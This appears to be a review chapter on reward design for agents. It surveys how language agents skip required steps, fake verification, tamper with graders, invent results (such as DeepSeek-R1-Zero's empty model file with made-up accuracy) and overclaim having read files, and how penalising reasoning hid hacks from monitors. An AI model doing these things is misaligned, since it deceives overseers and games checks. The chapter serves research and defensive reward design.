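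*HarnessMDP* (2026) trains a controller for the software around a language model. It proves the shaping guarantee for that setting and shows that rewards for particular patterns of action can change which policy is best. A bonus for every test run would be one such reward. The penalties in *Lean4AgenticRL* could in principle have the same effect, by making an agent avoid a third test run that it needs. The experiments in *HarnessMDP* set every potential to zero and reward only the final result, so they do not test whether shaping helps agents learn.

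The usual way of training language agents also limits what shaping can do. GRPO, a common algorithm, makes several attempts at the same task, compares their total rewards and gives every step in an attempt the same credit. As noted earlier, shaping doesn't change these comparisons, so it can guide the agent only if the algorithm gives each step its own return. *PGPO* (2026) does this for agents that otherwise receive a reward only at the end. It discounts rewards by one factor, η, and uses another, γ, only in its potential-difference term. If γ also acts as a discount, the guarantee holds only when γ equals η.

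With separate returns, each step in the bug-fixing example gets the final reward minus the potential at that point. A rerun at a potential of 0.7 gets 0.3 if the agent later succeeds and −0.7 if it fails. If the agent's true chance of success is also 0.7, the average credit for a rerun over many attempts is zero. But within a single successful attempt, every rerun still gets positive credit.

Other methods reward increments without the final correction. *A²TGPO* (2026) builds on a method that rewards a tool-using agent at each turn by the change in the probability the model gives to the correct answer. If a search raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the agent earns 0.3, and repeating the search earns nothing unless the probability rises again. The last turn receives the reward for the final answer instead. An agent that goes from 0.2 to 0.8 and then answers wrongly therefore keeps the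 0.6, whereas potential-based shaping would have subtracted it.

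## Language agents that leave out required steps

An agent rewarded only for the final result has no reason to take a step unless it improves the result as the grader measures it. Suppose a coding agent's fixes pass the grader 90 per cent of the time when it submits them untested and 95 per cent when it tests them first. If testing makes 6 per cent of its attempts run out of time, its success rate with testing is 0.94 × 0.95, or 89 per cent, so skipping the tests earns slightly more reward. If the grader cannot detect the errors that testing would catch, testing adds no reward even when it takes no time.

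Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking calls this "process-outcome decoupling". *AgenticRag-R1* (2026) points out that training can also reinforce bad steps, because a single reward for the whole attempt rewards wrong steps as much as right ones. On maths problems, *FAPO* (2025) found that 20 to 40 per cent of correct answers from several language models rested on flawed reasoning. That share fell during training but never reached zero, and the flawed solutions received the same reward as sound ones.

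A designer can add a process reward for the missing step. But if the reward only depends on whether a test ran or a search took place, the agent can earn it without doing the step properly. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 submissions that failed independent checks. In 15 of them, the agent changed its code after testing and never tested it again. Other agents ran tests that were too general to expose the error. One agent's program passed its own tests but failed all six of the benchmark's checks, so the agent would have earned the full reward for testing.

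### Skipped steps in the Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, ICML 2026) tests how often 13 language models take shortcuts when an honest solution is available. The tasks come in four families of six steps each: building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through server logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from fragments. The agent has a command line, Python and 15 minutes. The agent is instructed to complete the task, with no mention of cheating or monitoring.

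An agent may be given a single step or a chain of up to seven, in which later steps use the output of earlier ones. In a three-step log task, for example, the agent finds the time window of a fault, extracts the request numbers from that window and matches them to stored data. The grader recomputes each output, so a forged file fails even if its format is correct.

Each run is scored separately on whether the result is correct and whether the agent exploited the task. Fixed rules applied to the agent's commands and file changes determine the exploit score. Thaman checked 50 runs flagged as exploits by hand and found three false alarms. A check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits.

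Skipped verification falls under "sequence manipulation", which also covers forged completion markers, invented intermediate files and final reports written without doing the work. In one case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was assigned to train and evaluate a model. It read the submission checker, found that the checker never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with made-up accuracy figures. The other five categories are reading answers from stray files (leakage), altering the code that measures the result (tampering), exploiting loose output checks, tailoring the solution to visible tests, and disrupting the grader.

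Sequence manipulation made up 31 per cent of exploits, more than any other category, but the paper does not count skipped verification separately. The figure may also be too low for skipped steps overall, because a run that both tampers with the grader and skips a step has tampering as its primary category.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder variants | Main exploit types on standard tasks |
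|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | None |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% | Leakage |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | Leakage |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% | Leakage |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | Leakage, loose checks |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | Sequence manipulation, loose checks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% | Leakage, visible tests |
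| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | Sequence manipulation, tampering |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% | Sequence manipulation, loose checks |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% | Sequence manipulation, tampering |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | Tampering, sequence manipulation |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | Sequence manipulation, tampering |

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training, but developers then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. V3 used exploits in 0.6 per cent of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent. The confidence intervals are consistent with about 275 scored runs per model, which makes roughly 2 exploits for V3 and 38 for R1-Zero, a difference far too large to be chance. Sequence manipulation is among R1-Zero's main exploit types but not V3's, so skipped or faked steps probably account for a good part of the difference. As Thaman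 acknowledges, the two models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

The paper also reports the gap within each task family, but this adds little because V3's rates there are between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent, while a single exploit in the 60 or 70 runs per family would be more than 1 per cent.

The harder variants offer the same shortcuts but take more work to solve honestly, because they have more data, misleading files and tighter limits. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Every model's exploit rate rose, as one would expect when the required steps become longer and riskier while the shortcut stays easy. The increases for the two Claude 4.5 models are too small to be significant on their own. The paper also doesn't break down the harder variants by exploit type, so the extra exploits may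 not have been skipped steps.

Exploits also became more common in longer chains, jumping to an average of 8.1 per cent at five steps. Thaman suggests this is because the fifth step is the first whose result the agent cannot check for itself. That is plausible, but each model ran only five chains of each length, so the average reflects exploits in about 5 of 65 chains.

Among models that show their reasoning, 72 per cent of exploit episodes included a written rationale. The models typically described the shortcut as an efficient way to finish the task, for example by citing lack of time as a reason to invent results. The other 28 per cent of episodes had no written rationale, which limits what written reasoning can reveal about shortcuts.

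Thaman then made the tasks harder to exploit. Verifying intermediate steps, for instance by recomputing them, reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 4.4 per cent. Adding randomised file names, a protected grader and restricted file access brought it down to 0.8 per cent. Task success barely changed, falling from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent, so the agents could usually do the work when they couldn't take the shortcut.

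### Measurements of newer models

The newest models in Thaman's results are Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, from late 2025, and studies of later models use different tests. Of these studies, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures omitted work most directly. The researchers asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and Grok-4.6, to review collections of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service. A file counted as read if the agent saw even one line found only in that file. All the files fitted within the models' context limits, yet agents left at least one unread in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. Claude Fable 5 did best, opening every file in 47 of 100 runs.

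In 80.4 per cent of the incomplete runs, the agent either claimed to have read everything or did not disclose that it hadn't. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 per cent of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that opened every file. Smyth and colleagues suggest that giving a single reward at the end of each training attempt may reinforce such reports, but they did not train any models to test this. They designed the tasks to be demanding, so the rates may be lower in everyday use.

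*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) audited coding tasks that agents using newer models had passed. On SWE-Bench Pro, it confirmed cheating on 73 per cent of the tasks for Claude Fable 5 but 11 per cent for Fable 5.1, and on 68 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol but none for GPT-6 Astra. Much of the cheating involved finding the reference solution in the project's version history. An agent that copies the solution skips the whole problem, so these figures do not measure how often agents leave out a single check.

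The figures from different tests also cannot be read as a trend. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models in 21 text games with planted loopholes and found that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another.

### Searching without using the results

A research agent answers questions by calling search tools several times. Its reward usually depends on whether its answer is correct and its output is properly formatted, including its tool calls. An agent that already knows the answer can therefore earn full reward by running a search and ignoring the results. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this "tool-call hacking".

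In one demonstration, researchers replaced search results with the single word "content". DeepResearcher, an agent trained on the usual rewards, wrote that it had found the information and moved on to its next check. An agent trained with Proof-of-Use marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool.

Proof-of-Use gives every search result an identification number. After each tool call, the agent must state whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite the ones it will use. The total reward is the average of three parts:

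- **Citation.** Each step earns 1 if the statement is well formed and consistent and the cited results exist, and −1 otherwise.
- **Sensitivity to evidence.** The program picks a step in which the agent called the results helpful, replaces the cited text with something unrelated, and measures how far the agent's probability of saying "helpful" falls. For a step marked unhelpful, it inserts a relevant-looking passage and measures how far the probability rises.
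- **Answer.** Early in training, this part depends mainly on whether the cited evidence supports the answer. As the agent improves, the weight shifts to whether the answer is correct.

With the citation reward alone, an agent could still cite any result at random. The second part of the reward makes that less rewarding. If the agent's probability of answering "helpful" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when the evidence is removed, it receives 0.7, whereas an agent that answers "helpful" regardless receives 0.

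However, the test changes only the agent's verdict on the evidence, not its final answer. Neither the test nor the answer reward would detect an agent that judged search results accurately, cited a passage that happened to agree with what it already knew, and answered from memory.

Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way and tested it on seven sets of questions. When a language model graded the answers, the trained model had the highest score on all seven sets and averaged 67 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 per cent for DeepResearcher trained with the same tools. When the researchers instead measured word overlap with the reference answers, another method did better on three of the sets.

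DeepResearcher sent 94.6 per cent of its calls to web search and 3.2 per cent to the tool that opens pages, while the Proof-of-Use agent spread its calls more evenly. Adding an irrelevant tool lowered DeepResearcher's score on a set of biomedical questions from 38.9 to 31.8, and the Proof-of-Use agent's from 45.6 to 43.9. These results fit the idea that the Proof-of-Use agent relies more on what it retrieves, but the evidence is indirect. The paper does not measure how often either agent ignored its search results, so the size of the reduction in tool-call hacking is unknown.

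### Checklists with prerequisites

In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) reward tool-using agents for satisfying items on a checklist for each turn of a conversation. A language model writes the checklist from an example conversation, giving each item a yes-or-no question, a weight and any prerequisites. Another model judges after every step which items the agent has satisfied. The agent earns an item's weight once, when the item changes from unsatisfied to satisfied, and only if its prerequisites were satisfied before that step.

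Suppose an airline agent earns 0.2 for finding a booking, 0.3 for checking whether it qualifies for a refund and 0.5 for issuing the refund, but the refund counts only if the agent has done the check. Doing all three earns 1. Finding the booking and issuing the refund without the check earns only 0.2, whereas it would earn 0.7 if each step were scored independently.

The prerequisites address skipping, and rewarding each item only once addresses lingering. The once-only rule depends on a consistent judge, because an item could earn its weight twice if the judge wrongly marks it unsatisfied and then satisfied again. Prerequisites also do not guarantee that the agent uses what it finds. If an item checks only whether the agent called the eligibility tool, the agent can call the tool, ignore a refusal and issue the refund anyway.

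CM2's best-known design choice, using many criteria but assigning reward at few points, addresses neither failure. The judge checks each criterion separately, but training adds up the results and gives every step in the attempt the same credit. When Zhang and colleagues gave each step its own credit instead, the agent learned faster at first, but training collapsed earlier. They attribute the earlier collapse to random errors by the judge, which have more effect when each step's credit depends on its own verdict.

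Failing an item marked as strict ends the conversation. This should discourage skipping, but it may not, because the formula averages the reward over the turns in the attempt. If only the turns the agent reached are counted, an agent that skips a strict check and scores 0.7 in its only turn gets a higher reward than one that scores 1.0 in the first turn and 0.3 in the second, which averages 0.65.

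CM2, trained from an 8-billion-parameter model, scored 26.8 per cent on τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, compared with 18.4 per cent for a version that imitated the same training conversations. On ToolSandbox, another test of tool use, the scores were 68.2 and 55.3. The checklist reward improved overall performance, but the experiments did not include a version without prerequisites, so they do not show how much the prerequisite rule reduced skipping.

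### Steps an agent can safely leave out

Some steps that look required are redundant. In *Learning What to Skip*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a workflow in which one language-model agent plans, two solve the problem independently, a fourth verifies the solutions and a fifth summarises the result. They ran each task with the full workflow and again with one component removed. They counted an omission as safe if it did not lower the reward.

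From these pairs, they trained a simple classifier to predict when the workflow could skip the verifier or the summariser. Extra rules block some omissions. On programming tasks, for example, the workflow can skip the verifier only if both solutions pass the available tests. Otherwise it runs the verifier and may then skip the summariser. The table gives the results with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

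| Task | Accuracy, full workflow | Accuracy with omissions | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, skipping the verifier | 65.2% | 66.4% | 25.1% |
| MATH, skipping the summariser | 65.2% | 65.2% | 18.4% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 88.5% | 88.5% | 20.6% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 73.0% | 73.0% | 8.6% |
| MBPP (short programs), first set | 69.0% | 70.0% | 28.5% |
| MBPP, second set | 63.0% | 63.0% | 31.2% |

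Skipping a later agent sometimes raised accuracy because that agent would have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. On MATH, the classifier skipped the component on all 250 problems, so a fixed rule to skip it would have done just as well. The choice mattered more on the second set of programs, where always skipping the verifier lowered accuracy from 63 to 61 per cent. In two cases, both solvers had made the same mistake, which the verifier would have corrected. Their agreement was therefore a poor reason to skip the verifier, but running the programs exposed the error.

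Those programming results may depend on having the grading tests in advance, which would leave little need for a verifier. The verifier's program passed the available tests on 69 tasks in the first set and 63 in the second, exactly matching the full workflow's accuracy. This suggests that the same tests were used to approve omissions and to grade the final programs.

Xu and colleagues' definition of safety works only if the reward covers everything the task requires. Suppose the airline agent always checks eligibility, and 98 per cent of refund requests are valid. If the reward depends only on whether the refund was correct, skipping the check would count as safe in those 98 per cent of cases, even if the airline's rules require the check every time.

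Leaving out a step is a sound omission if the step is only a means to a result and someone can check the result without it. Using a verifier on a maths problem is usually such a step. If the task requires the step in itself, as with a customer's consent or a mandatory eligibility check, leaving it out is a bypass even when the outcome is right.

Graders that check only the outcome miss skipped steps. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, reviewed airline and retail conversations that a benchmark had marked as successful. The agent violated procedure in 27 to 78 per cent of them, depending on the model and setting. The violations included false statements about policy and unauthorised actions, so these figures do not measure how often agents skipped steps. The reviewer was GPT-5, which was also one of the three models under review.

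Some steps are only a means to a result, but nobody can check the result without them. In a security audit, for example, an agent reads every file to find defects. If it skips some files, a report that lists no defects looks the same whether or not those files were safe. The designer should require such a step by giving the completion reward only when there is evidence that the agent did it.

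## How to test a staged reward for both failures

A designer can find many bad incentives before training by writing a few episodes by hand and adding up the reward for each. These should include a completed run, a stall in each stage, a loop for every reward the agent could collect twice, a run that skips a required stage, and a run that completes the task in another valid order. Both completed runs should earn more total reward than any of the others.

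### Scoring episodes by hand

The drawer task has only one valid order, so the last row of the table below uses a recovery instead. In that row, the robot shuts the drawer too early, reopens it at step 40, puts the object in at step 70 and finishes at step 100. The discount factor is 0.99 and the time limit is 200 steps. The first three rewards use the faulty completion check, which requires only a shut drawer and a clear table. The fourth is the reward machine described earlier, which gives 0.1 for placing the object and 1 for closing the drawer with the object inside.

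| Episode | Level reward | 1 per stage, repeatable | Once per stage, 10 for closing | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the task at step 80 | 54.1 | 1.87 | 5.9 | 0.51 |
| Never opens the drawer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opens the drawer, then waits | 68.5 | 0.82 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Places the object, then waits | 115.8 | 1.42 | 1.4 | 0.06 |
| Opens and shuts the empty drawer | 35.2 | 7.29 | 0.8 | 0 |
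| Sweeps the object onto the floor | 2.7 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 0 |
| Shuts too early, recovers, completes | 52.1 | 2.35 | 5.0 | 0.42 |

The level reward ranks waiting first, the repeatable bonuses rank looping first, and the one-time bonuses rank sweeping first. Only the reward machine ranks both completed runs above every failure. The repeatable bonuses also give the robot more reward for shutting the drawer too early and recovering than for doing the task properly the first time.

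The calculation has to match the training set-up. If the algorithm adds an estimate of the reward after the time limit, waiting with the object inside is worth 142 under the level reward instead of 115.8. If the last step often fails, the designer should average the completed run with failed attempts, because the risk of failure can make waiting the better choice under an increment reward.

To test a learned reward, people can act out the episodes by remote control and have the model score the recordings. Shuffling the stages of an existing recording takes less work, but it creates jumps that would not occur in a real attempt. For a language agent, the designer can edit a successful transcript, for example by repeating a test run three times or deleting a required check, and see whether the score rises.

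### Scoring the initial policy's own attempts

Hand-made episodes cover only the failures that somebody thought of, and a policy that already completes the task some of the time will produce others. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. A policy learned from demonstrations opened the middle drawer in 17 per cent of 512 attempts. In another 14 per cent, it pulled the upper drawer further open instead, which the researchers call a wrong-object failure. This resembles skipping, because the robot may receive the completion reward without opening the middle drawer.

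The researchers then trained the policy on RoboMeter's estimate of the probability that each attempt had succeeded. Over five training runs, success rose by an average of 10.2 percentage points, but wrong-object failures rose by 10.9. In five runs that used the simulator's exact measure of completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.6, an increase that could be due to chance. A designer who monitored only reward and success would have seen both rise in the RoboMeter runs and had no reason to stop.

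RoboMeter had also looked accurate on the recorded attempts. When the researchers paired successes with failures, it scored the success higher in 85 per cent of pairs. But 352 of the 424 failures did not involve the wrong object, and most of these made little progress and were easy to score low. Against wrong-object failures alone, the figure was 54 per cent, close to chance. The average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts. The scores reflected whether the robot opened a drawer, but largely not whether it was the drawer named in the instruction.

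Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalises departures from the initial policy. In the ideal case, this training multiplies each attempt's probability by exp(r/β), where r is the attempt's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The average scores above imply that the other failures averaged about 0.18. If every attempt scored its group's average and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17 to 30 per cent and wrong-object failures from 14 to 23 per cent, while the other failures would fall from 69 to 47 per cent. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average reward is above the average for all attempts, so a failure can spread even if it scores lower than success.

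The highest individual scores matter more under stronger optimisation. In a restricted version of the experiment, training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences that determined how the policy behaved. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 4 to 28 out of 32 attempts, and successes fell from 11 to 2.

The formula leads to a check that a designer can run before training:

1. Run the initial policy, for a few hundred attempts if possible.
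2. Label each attempt as a success, the failure of interest or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the proposed reward.
4. Compare the average score of the failure with that of the attempts it competes with. If the failure scores higher, training will probably make it more common.

In the drawer task, the check compares wrong-object failures with all other attempts. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube of nearly the same red nearby. The initial policy chose between the cubes mainly by position, so the check compared stacks using the decoy only with stacks using the correct cube. The reward model, RoboMeter, gave higher scores when the cube came from one of the two positions. When the decoy stood there, the check predicted more wrong-cube stacks, and training raised their rate from 20 to 69 per cent. When the researchers swapped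 the cubes, the check predicted no increase, and training reduced the rate from 18 per cent to zero. The reward model had the same bias in both cases, so a designer cannot judge it safe without testing it on the scenes and policy that training will use.

The check's prediction held in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of the predictions before training. But the initial attempts contain only behaviour that the policy already shows, and training can produce new behaviour. If the policy never waits beside an open drawer in those attempts, the designer can't tell from them that the reward for waiting is too high, and so still needs the hand-made episodes.

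Luo and colleagues tested the check only on wrong-object failures, but the same reasoning should apply to lingering if the designer compares discounted returns. Suppose that, of the drawer robot's first 100 attempts, 10 complete the task, 20 place the object and wait, and 70 never open the drawer. Under the level reward, completing the task returns 54.1 and waiting returns 115.8. Both exceed the average return of 28.6, so both would become more common early in training. The success rate would therefore rise at that stage even though the reward favours waiting.

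### Repairing the reward

Stopping training earlier only limited the damage, because wrong-object failures grew steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point. The researchers therefore changed the images RoboMeter scored. After each attempt, they copied the simulator's state, returned every object the instruction did not name to its starting position, and rendered the images again. This removed any stack built with the decoy from the images but kept any stack built with the correct cube.

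| Task and reward | Average score, wrong-object failures | Average score, competing attempts | Wrong-object failures, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, RoboMeter | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, re-rendered images | 0.19 | 0.27 | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, RoboMeter | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, re-rendered images | 0.01 | 0.55 | 20% → 0% |

Stacking success rose from 19 to 82 per cent over three training runs. Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help, so the reset caused the improvement. The drawer policies trained only in simulation but were also tested on a real robot. Those trained on the original images made wrong-object failures in 24 per cent of 120 trials, and those trained on the re-rendered images in 11 per cent, with about the same success rate.

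A simpler rule gave no reward if any object not named in the instruction had moved more than 1 millimetre. In the drawer task, another drawer had moved that far in 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, so the rule withheld reward from nearly every success. After training, successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512. Scoring a sample of successful attempts with this rule before training would have revealed the problem.

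Re-rendering requires a simulator that can restore the scene, and it corrects only one kind of error. It would not detect an empty drawer, because the instruction names the drawer.

### What to record during training

Even a reward that passes both tests can fail as the policy changes, so the designer should record the return of timed-out and completed episodes, the success rate of each stage, the share of repeated states and the time spent in each stage. The designer has to determine completion independently of the reward, for example by reading the simulator's state or having a person check a sample of videos.

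| Measurement | Lingering | Skipping | Failed exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Timed-out episodes earn at least as much as a competent run | Episodes without a required stage earn at least as much as a competent run | Timed-out episodes earn less than a competent run |
| Success by stage | Drops after the stage that pays too well | A later stage succeeds more often than its prerequisite | Drops after the last stage the agent has learned |
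| Repeated states | High when the agent waits or loops | Usually low | High or low |
| Time per stage | Grows in one stage as the return rises | Close to zero in the missing stage | Long in one stage, with little change in return |

Lingering and failed exploration can look the same in every row except the first. If no episode has completed the task yet, the designer can use the return of the hand-made run for comparison. Lingering is also likely if success falls while the return keeps rising, because the agent had learned to finish the task and then stopped finishing it.

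Recording returns both before and after discounting is useful because discounting can change whether looping or finishing scores higher, as it did in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid world.

### Using the measurements to revise a reward

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) automated part of this process in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. A language model wrote a reward function as code, and an agent trained on it for 500 episodes. A program then checked the results and passed any warnings to the language model, which revised the code. After up to three trials, an agent trained from scratch on the final version for 3,000 episodes.

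One rule flagged possible reward hacking when the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20 per cent. Another flagged that the added rewards might be too weak when the average reward and success rate were both below 0.1. A third checked for a plateau, but it needed more than 1,000 episodes, so it never applied in the short trials.

The main tests used MiniGrid. In DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. When one reward function gave it 0.02 for every step forward, the agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5 per cent of the time. This would have been predictable from the condition for lingering. With the study's discount factor of 0.99 and a goal reward of at most 1, any stage that gives more than 0.01 per step is worth staying in. An agent that walks forward on more than half of its steps receives more than this.

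The table gives average success over about ten training runs. KeyCorridor is a related task set along a corridor.

| Reward | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Task reward only, 50% more training | 4.7% | 12.9% |
| Written by a person | 100.0% | 29.2% |
| Language model, first attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revised using success and reward figures only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
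| Revised using figures and a list of common failures | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revised using figures, the list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Extra training does not explain the improvement. The list of common failures seems to account for much of it, and the additional gain from the warnings is small and could be due to chance. In a stricter comparison, each of three language models received the list and a full description of the environment before its first attempt. Across the three models and two tasks, revision then changed success by −5.6 to +15.7 percentage points, and none of the six differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A designer may therefore get much of the benefit by warning the model about repeated rewards before it writes code.

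The warnings can also do harm. On KeyCorridor, removing the reward-hacking rule raised success from 71 to 100 per cent, although each version had only three runs. An agent that has learned the first stages but not the last can also earn high reward with low success, so the rule may flag normal progress. Comparing the agent's return with that of a completed run would be a better test than a fixed threshold of 0.5. In two simulated running tasks, the environment never reported success, so the rule gave a warning after every trial and the language model kept removing useful parts of the reward.

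### What written reasoning can show

Language agents often write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning can reveal a shortcut that isn't visible in the final result, as it often did in the Reward Hacking Benchmark. A designer might therefore be tempted to penalise reasoning that mentions shortcuts.

Google did this by accident in a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent during training, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the solution features track the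 number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the fall. Google uses the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

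Designers should use the log of the agent's actions to detect skipped checks and repeated commands, and read the agent's reasoning for clues about why they happened. They can also track what share of the shortcuts found in the log are missing from the reasoning. If that share rises during training, a lack of suspicious reasoning becomes weaker evidence that the agent did the work.
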